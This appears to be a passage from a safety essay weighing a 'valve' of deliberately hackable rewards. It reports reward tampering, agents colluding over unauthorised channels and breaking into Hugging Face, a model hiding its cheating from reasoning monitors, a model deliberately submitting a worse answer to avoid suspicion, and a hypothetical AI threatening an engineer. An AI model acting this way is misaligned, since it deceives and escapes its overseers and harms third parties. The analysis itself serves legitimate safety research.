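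Other experiments had similar results. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* put models in four training games with built-in loopholes, including one for reward tampering and one for self-evaluation, and found that the models often learned to exploit the loopholes. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes an experiment by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Goodfire gave models mathematical puzzles and a file of answers, and told them not to open the file. Ordinary training taught them to open it almost every time. The models were about a three-hundredth the size of the leading ones. Goodfire sharply reduced the cheating by training against internal signs of it.

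The leading released models usually don't use such hacks. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from the security company Gray Swan, which tested models in 25 scenarios that offered a chance to cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 per cent of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 did so 4.1 per cent of the time. Models from several other developers cheated more than 10 per cent of the time. Even small rates matter when an agent has many chances to cheat, since an agent that cheats 0.8 per cent of the time has about a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent opportunities.

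A model might decline a hack because it has no interest in reward, or because it expects a grader to punish cheating. Gray Swan's low hacking rates don't show which reason applies, though the method of opposite beliefs might. Either way, the low rates are a problem for the valve, because developers who train a model not to cheat also train it to leave a valve alone, unless they teach it that this particular hack is allowed.

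Developers could instead leave hacks open during training, so that the model learns to use them. The jump in gpt-oss-120b's gap from 33 to 86 points suggests that practice at hacking can make a model more of a reward-seeker in general, which would allow the valve to work on it. But Ozer and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment in which models that learned to exploit coding rewards also became misaligned in broader ways, and attempted sabotage in 12 per cent of trials in a test involving safety research. A model that sabotages safety research may have acquired aims that no reward hack would satisfy.

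### How far ahead reward-seekers look

The dilemma depends heavily on whether trained reward-seekers care only about the current episode. Ozer and colleagues report that Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and Hubinger tested this directly in 2026 by training a deliberately misaligned reward-seeker. It behaved very differently from ordinary models, but they found no evidence that it sought reward beyond the episode or had a general drive to preserve itself.

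This is the most relevant evidence so far against premise 4, because the agent certainly pursued reward and still lacked the trait that would make it defend the channel. However, it comes from one study of an artificial case. A reward-seeker that cares about the long run has reason to behave well during testing, so the weight of a negative result depends on what share of such agents the tests would expose. Suppose half of all trained reward-seekers care about the long run. If the tests would expose four-fifths of those, a negative result cuts the chance that this agent is one of them from 50 to about 17 per cent. If the tests would expose only a fifth, it cuts the chance to about 44 per cent.

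The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is evidence from outside a planned experiment. In OpenAI's account, as Ozer and colleagues summarise it, the agents were looking for solutions to cybersecurity challenges to do better on them. Booth likewise writes that AI systems in the year's incidents were trying to maximise test scores rather than dominate the world. The agents were persistent, and some tried to hide what they were doing. Hugging Face then disabled the affected service and removed the agents' access. Ozer and colleagues describe nothing resembling an attempt to secure a lasting source of reward.

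That is how short-run reward-seekers would behave, and it fits the view behind the proposal to give escaped AIs their answers if they identify themselves. But the agents had little to defend once they had submitted their solutions. A long-run reward-seeker too weak to take over might also have fetched the solutions and then kept quiet. This is harder to rule out because the complete transcripts are not public.

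The agents' cooperation is more puzzling. Ozer and colleagues cite an independent investigation by METR, which found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages through an unauthorised channel, and that about 700 of them later took part in the intrusion. The agents may have cared only about their own scores and shared what they found to get useful information in return, or they may have wanted other copies to score well. In the second case, they might later protect a hack for the other copies' benefit. We can't tell from the number of messages which motive they had.

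Some models do protect a hack on a small scale. Højmark and colleagues cite an episode in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A short-run reward-seeker would have done the same if a check could lower its score for that task. But if later checks could not change the score, the model must have cared about something further off, such as its own future or its reputation with its developers.

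Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by adapting the method of opposite beliefs. They would train one copy of a model to believe that developers check for cheating only after a score is final, and another to believe that developers check before then. A short-run reward-seeker would hide its cheating only if it believed the check came before the score was final, while a long-run reward-seeker would hide it in both cases if being caught could reduce its later reward.

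On present evidence, premise 4 is weaker for current models than its defenders assumed. Training seems able to produce reward-seekers, and neither the direct test nor the incident gives any sign that they want reward in the distant future. But researchers have studied few models, mostly on tasks that end with a single score.

A model's horizon might also lengthen after training, and tests during training would miss this change. Redwood Research notes another route besides those described earlier. A deployed model may have no reward to seek, which could prompt it to reconsider what it wants. Højmark and colleagues similarly point out that when no grader is present, nothing ties a reward-seeker's behaviour to what its developers intended.

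A model could even learn to defend its reward out of habit, without looking ahead. A commenter on *Physics of RL* described how training might reinforce a little accidental wireheading, then more of it, until the model reliably set its reward very high and stopped anyone from changing it. Training could teach the defensive part of this habit only if people tried to repair the reward channel while the model was still earning reward from it. Developers would give the model that practice if they patched a hack during a training run and left the model able to block the patch.

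## What developers do after an AI hacks its reward

An AI that hacks its reward and then harms nobody is no longer useful to its developers. They wanted software or research, and it only keeps a number at the maximum. Wei Dai therefore expected them to replace it. The next design would probably be unsafe too, since developers whose AI has just hacked its reward are still far from building a safe one.

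Suppose that each new AI hacks its reward harmlessly with probability v, causes a catastrophe with probability h, and is safe and useful with probability s, and that nothing else can happen. If the developers try again after every harmless hack, the chance that they eventually cause a catastrophe is

h/(h + s)

The valve's success rate, v, does not appear in the formula for the chance of an eventual catastrophe. If h is 0.09 and s is 0.01, the valve works nine times in ten, but that chance is still 90 per cent. Developers with no valve face the same risk if they build nine catastrophic AIs for every safe one. The valve gives developers an average of ten attempts instead of one, which helps only if they learn enough from them to raise s relative to h.

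### Making the hack harder

Developers will probably also try to make each hack harder than the last. A participant in the 2019 thread agreed with Wei Dai that the builder would try again, and imagined the builder adding obstacles until an AI killed the builder to reach its reward. The participant hoped the AI would spare everyone else.

An AI with a discount factor of 0.99 might have two ways to get the same reward. It could hack the reward quietly, with a 90 per cent chance of success after 10 steps, or threaten the engineer who maintains the reward channel, with a 30 per cent chance of success after 50 steps. The quiet hack would be worth about 0.81 of an immediate and certain hack, and the threat about 0.18. Better software security might cut the quiet hack's chance of success to 10 per cent, which would reduce its value to about 0.09 and make threatening the engineer the better option.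 If the developers protected the engineer as well, ordinary work might become the AI's best source of reward, at least until it could defeat both protections.

OpenAI hardened its systems in July 2026, before the intrusion at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its agents had been misusing an internal service for installing software packages to reach the internet and leave one another messages. Their activity caused an outage on 4 July. The security team blocked a known route to administrator access, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which incidentally erased the messages. By 8 July the agents had found another way onto the internet and started a new message board, and within days they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

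The repairs may not have pushed the agents towards Hugging Face. The repairs had left other weaknesses open, and the people in charge thought they were dealing with an outage rather than cheating AIs. But the episode shows that one round of hardening can gain very little time when the AI is good at finding security flaws.

### Whether partial safety work does harm

The contributor who proposed the valve in 2019 concluded from this problem that safety work has an "uncanny valley", in which developers have made the reward hard to hack without making the AI safe. Very little safety work leaves the reward easy to hack, and enough of it produces an AI that doesn't want to hack it. The contributor asked how wide the valley was and how close the field had come to it. The contributor also speculated that work on safer self-driving cars or on reducing AIs' side effects might do more harm than good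 if it helped developers past the stage at which their AIs would otherwise have disabled themselves.

The argument depends on the contributor's claim that early hacking could keep an unsecured AI from becoming superintelligent. Wei Dai answered that this obstacle would not last, because people want AIs that do something other than hack their reward. Capabilities researchers would therefore secure the channels even if safety researchers refused to help, and this would not slow them down much. The contributor did not dispute this, and replied that the point was mainly a new consideration in prioritising safety work.

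Wei Dai's answer is convincing as advice to safety researchers. If a company will make its reward harder to hack anyway, they can't prevent that by refusing to help. At most, they can delay it by however long the company takes to do the work alone. OpenAI's behaviour fits the prediction that companies will do this work anyway. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI describes training its models not to exploit weaknesses in rewards and graders, and isolating the systems that run their code. A company that sells AI agents has commercial reasons to do both. But Wei Dai's answer doesn't settle whether making the reward harder to hack is dangerous, whoever does it.

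The Hugging Face incident provides some evidence that an AI can do more harm when its reward looks hard to hack. The agents' task was to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they found a way to cheat on every such task within four hours. But they kept going, because they had read a public description of the test and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the string. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer rather than for answers. OpenAI's own version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents did real damage trying to get past a safeguard that did not exist. A scorer that looked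 easier to fool might have satisfied them on the first day.

Other findings from the same incident are evidence against the idea that a moderate amount of safety work is worse than very little. The agents were running without many of the protections that OpenAI gives its public products. In later tests, OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its public chatbot could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of task. Partial measures can therefore greatly reduce harmful behaviour in current models, even though they don't make a model safe in the sense the 2019 argument requires. That argument may still apply to AIs capable enough to defeat such measures.

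### Training against what gets caught

Developers can penalise the hack and continue training the same AI instead of starting again with a new design. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (Ajeya Cotra, Cold Takes, 2022) describes where this might lead. In its scenario, a company called Magma trains an AI called Alex on many kinds of task, using human feedback and automatic scores. Magma sometimes catches Alex doing something flagrant, such as bypassing security. It then gives the behaviour a large negative reward, looks for similar cases in its records, and invents situations in which Alex might do the same thing so that it can train that away too.

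Cotra expects these measures to dramatically reduce the misbehaviour Magma can detect. But misbehaviour Magma can't detect still earns reward, so training favours an AI that avoids anything people might discover and punish later. Cotra describes this as selecting for patience. A takeover fast enough to stop Magma from changing the reward would still earn Alex the maximum reward, because nobody could penalise it afterwards.

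An invented example shows how Magma could misread the numbers. Say that Alex cheats crudely in 10 per cent of its attempts, cheats carefully in another 10 per cent, and works honestly in the rest. Magma catches 90 per cent of the crude cheating and 10 per cent of the careful cheating. Alex earns 0 when Magma catches it cheating, 1 when it cheats undetected, and 0.6 on average when it works honestly. If each round of training scales the share of each kind of attempt by its average reward, as in the earlier example about graders, crude cheating has almost vanished after five rounds. Magma now catches Alex cheating in about 5 per cent of attempts, down from 10 per cent. But Alex cheats in 49 per cent of attempts, up from 20 per cent.

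The cycle could also remove short-run reward-seekers, the agents for which the valve works best. In Cold Takes' *Appendices*, Cotra lists ways Alex might exploit its reward channel, such as editing the records that human evaluators see, changing the scoring website so that a "thumbs down" counts as a "thumbs up", or bribing an employee. Cotra thinks an AI that cares about short-term reward might take these opportunities, whereas one with longer-term goals might avoid them because discovery could lead to retraining. If developers retrain or replace every AI that takes an easy hack, the one they finally release will be one that didn't take it. That AI may have no interest in reward, or it may be a long-run reward-seeker waiting for a better opportunity. Short-run reward-seekers could therefore be rare among released AIs even if they are common among newly trained ones.

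Part of the cycle has experimental support. Live Science's *Punishing AI doesn't stop it from lying and cheating* describes a 2025 study in which OpenAI used one model to monitor another's written reasoning during programming tasks. The monitored model often wrote openly that it planned to cheat. When the researchers penalised such reasoning, it learned to hide its plans and continued to cheat. This is good evidence that training can remove the signs of cheating without stopping it. It is weaker evidence for Cotra's prediction about patience, since the model was still trying to score well on its current task.

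The agents in the Hugging Face incident were not especially patient either. They tried to falsify their own records, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts investigators examined contained commands that disguised what the agent was running, but they did this to deceive the automatic scorer. Cotra judged that they had made little effort to hide from people, though they easily could have. OpenAI also found that complex cheating had become more common during one of the training runs behind the main model, because training had rewarded it. That was a failure to catch cheating at all, which comes before the cycle in Cotra's scenario.

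Cotra assumes that Magma is racing to develop its AI and responds to each warning in the most straightforward way, but a company could respond differently. Redwood Research proposed satiation partly as a way out of this cycle. OpenAI has begun to reward models for recognising that a task is broken or impossible and then asking for help or stopping. That gives an AI a permitted way to earn reward when it is stuck, which many of OpenAI's agents lacked in July. Cotra also accepts that planted opportunities to cheat could deter an AI from taking some real ones, because it could not always tell them apart. The deterrent would weaken as the AI got better at recognising tests.

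### The valve as an alarm

Even if the builder replaces every AI that hacks its reward, the builder could learn something from the hack. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, suggest using the score as a trip wire that turns an AI off if it scores far higher than expected. Its developers can then assume that it has escaped its confinement and is changing its reward directly. Williams and Yampolskiy cite an AI that found a flaw in a video game in 2018 that let it change its score. It made a series of apparently random moves, and its score shot up although it was no longer progressing through the game.

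A planted hack could make this alarm more reliable. When AI is improving quickly, an honest system may often score higher than expected. Suppose one training run in a thousand contains a hack, and an alarm for high scores goes off in 90 per cent of those runs and 1 per cent of honest ones. Only about 8 per cent of the alarms would be real. An AI working honestly has no reason to touch a planted hack, so an alarm attached to one might go off in only one honest run in 10,000. If it still caught 90 per cent of hacks, about 90 per cent of its alarms would be real.

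The alarm can work only if the AI uses the hack openly. The test in the July incident had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. A sudden run of correct answers to them should have aroused suspicion. But many agents kept working for days after finding the right answer, because they expected the scorer to reject it. An AI that understood the alarm could also avoid setting it off by raising its reward only to a believable level. If developers train their AI not to take the planted hack, they will lose the alarm, and the AI may still have the motive that the alarm was meant to reveal.

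Someone also has to act on the alarm. Williams and Yampolskiy list four things that determine whether people can intervene in time: how long the AI's outputs take to have an effect, how well people can observe the system, how closely they watch it, and whether they can correct a problem once they find it. OpenAI's main failure was not watching closely enough. One of its teams noticed an agent using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled the outage in July did not know what this meant. The alert that exposed the agents' activity came on 19 July, 54 days after an agent first reached the internet. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it had not run them on these tests. It believes its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

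OpenAI has since set itself the aim of issuing an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A response within an hour is fast enough for agents that take four hours to find a cheat and days to carry out an intrusion, but it would be far too slow for an AI that could secure its reward channel within minutes.

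The AI must also be unable to turn off the alarm. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the two organizations it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards.

### The valve as evidence

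A hack might also persuade people outside the company that AI is dangerous. The commenter in the 2019 thread who expected a second attempt within weeks made an exception for an AI that destroyed itself spectacularly, perhaps by seizing nuclear weapons to send a huge electromagnetic pulse through its own circuits. The commenter thought enough people might then see the danger to stop everyone from trying again. But a valve that worked this way would do serious harm. A quiet hack, by contrast, looks like an ordinary software fault, and developers could fix it without telling anyone.

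OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", and Cotra considered it more than halfway from the reward hacks known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. But Cotra warned that it might be the last warning this clear, because later agents could hide their tracks from human investigators and companies could play down what they found.

Companies drew different conclusions from the summer's incidents. OpenAI paused some of its training, while Anthropic, whose models had also gained unauthorised access to systems during testing, said its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that both were slowing some releases but neither was stopping. Cotra later wrote that both had reported slowing their reinforcement learning. The incident alone might have had less effect on OpenAI, which had another reason to slow down because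 its next model, Astra, seemed close to a critical level of hacking ability.

A planted hack gives clearer evidence of an AI's motives than a large intrusion, where investigators had to read huge numbers of messages to learn what the agents were after. If an AI abandons a task it can do and instead uses a hack that offers only reward, there are fewer possible explanations, though habit is still one. To persuade a sceptic, the developers would need to publish the records, let outsiders repeat the test on other models, and explain why an AI that did no harm this time might do harm later.

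### The valve as delay

Developers lose time replacing the AI after each harmless hack. Suppose that a replacement takes three weeks and the valve works nine times in ten. If that success rate never changed, developers could expect nine harmless hacks, or 27 weeks of delay, before an AI did something else. If each round of hardening halved the rate, they could expect only about 1.4 harmless hacks, or roughly four weeks of delay.

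Three weeks may even be an overestimate. After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. In September, another of its research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company paused again. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that this pause lasted 11 days. Both pauses followed behaviour much more alarming than an AI sitting idle with its reward at the maximum, which would probably have caused less delay.

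The value of a delay depends on what developers do with it. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and fixed the flaws they found before resuming training on 1 October. It had also moved staff to alignment work during the first pause. Better containment lowers h, the chance of catastrophe, for AIs that can't get past it. It also makes a harmless hack less likely and does little to change the AI's goals. Alignment research might raise s, the chance that the next AI is safe, but a few weeks is a short time for that.

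The delay also has to affect more than one company. If a rival keeps training while OpenAI repairs its systems, the rival's AIs limit how much time the world gains. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety organisation Fathom, told Axios that how long such efforts last will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for companies to verify that their models are aligned. A valve makes this verification harder if developers take the end of reward hacking as proof that they have fixed the AI.
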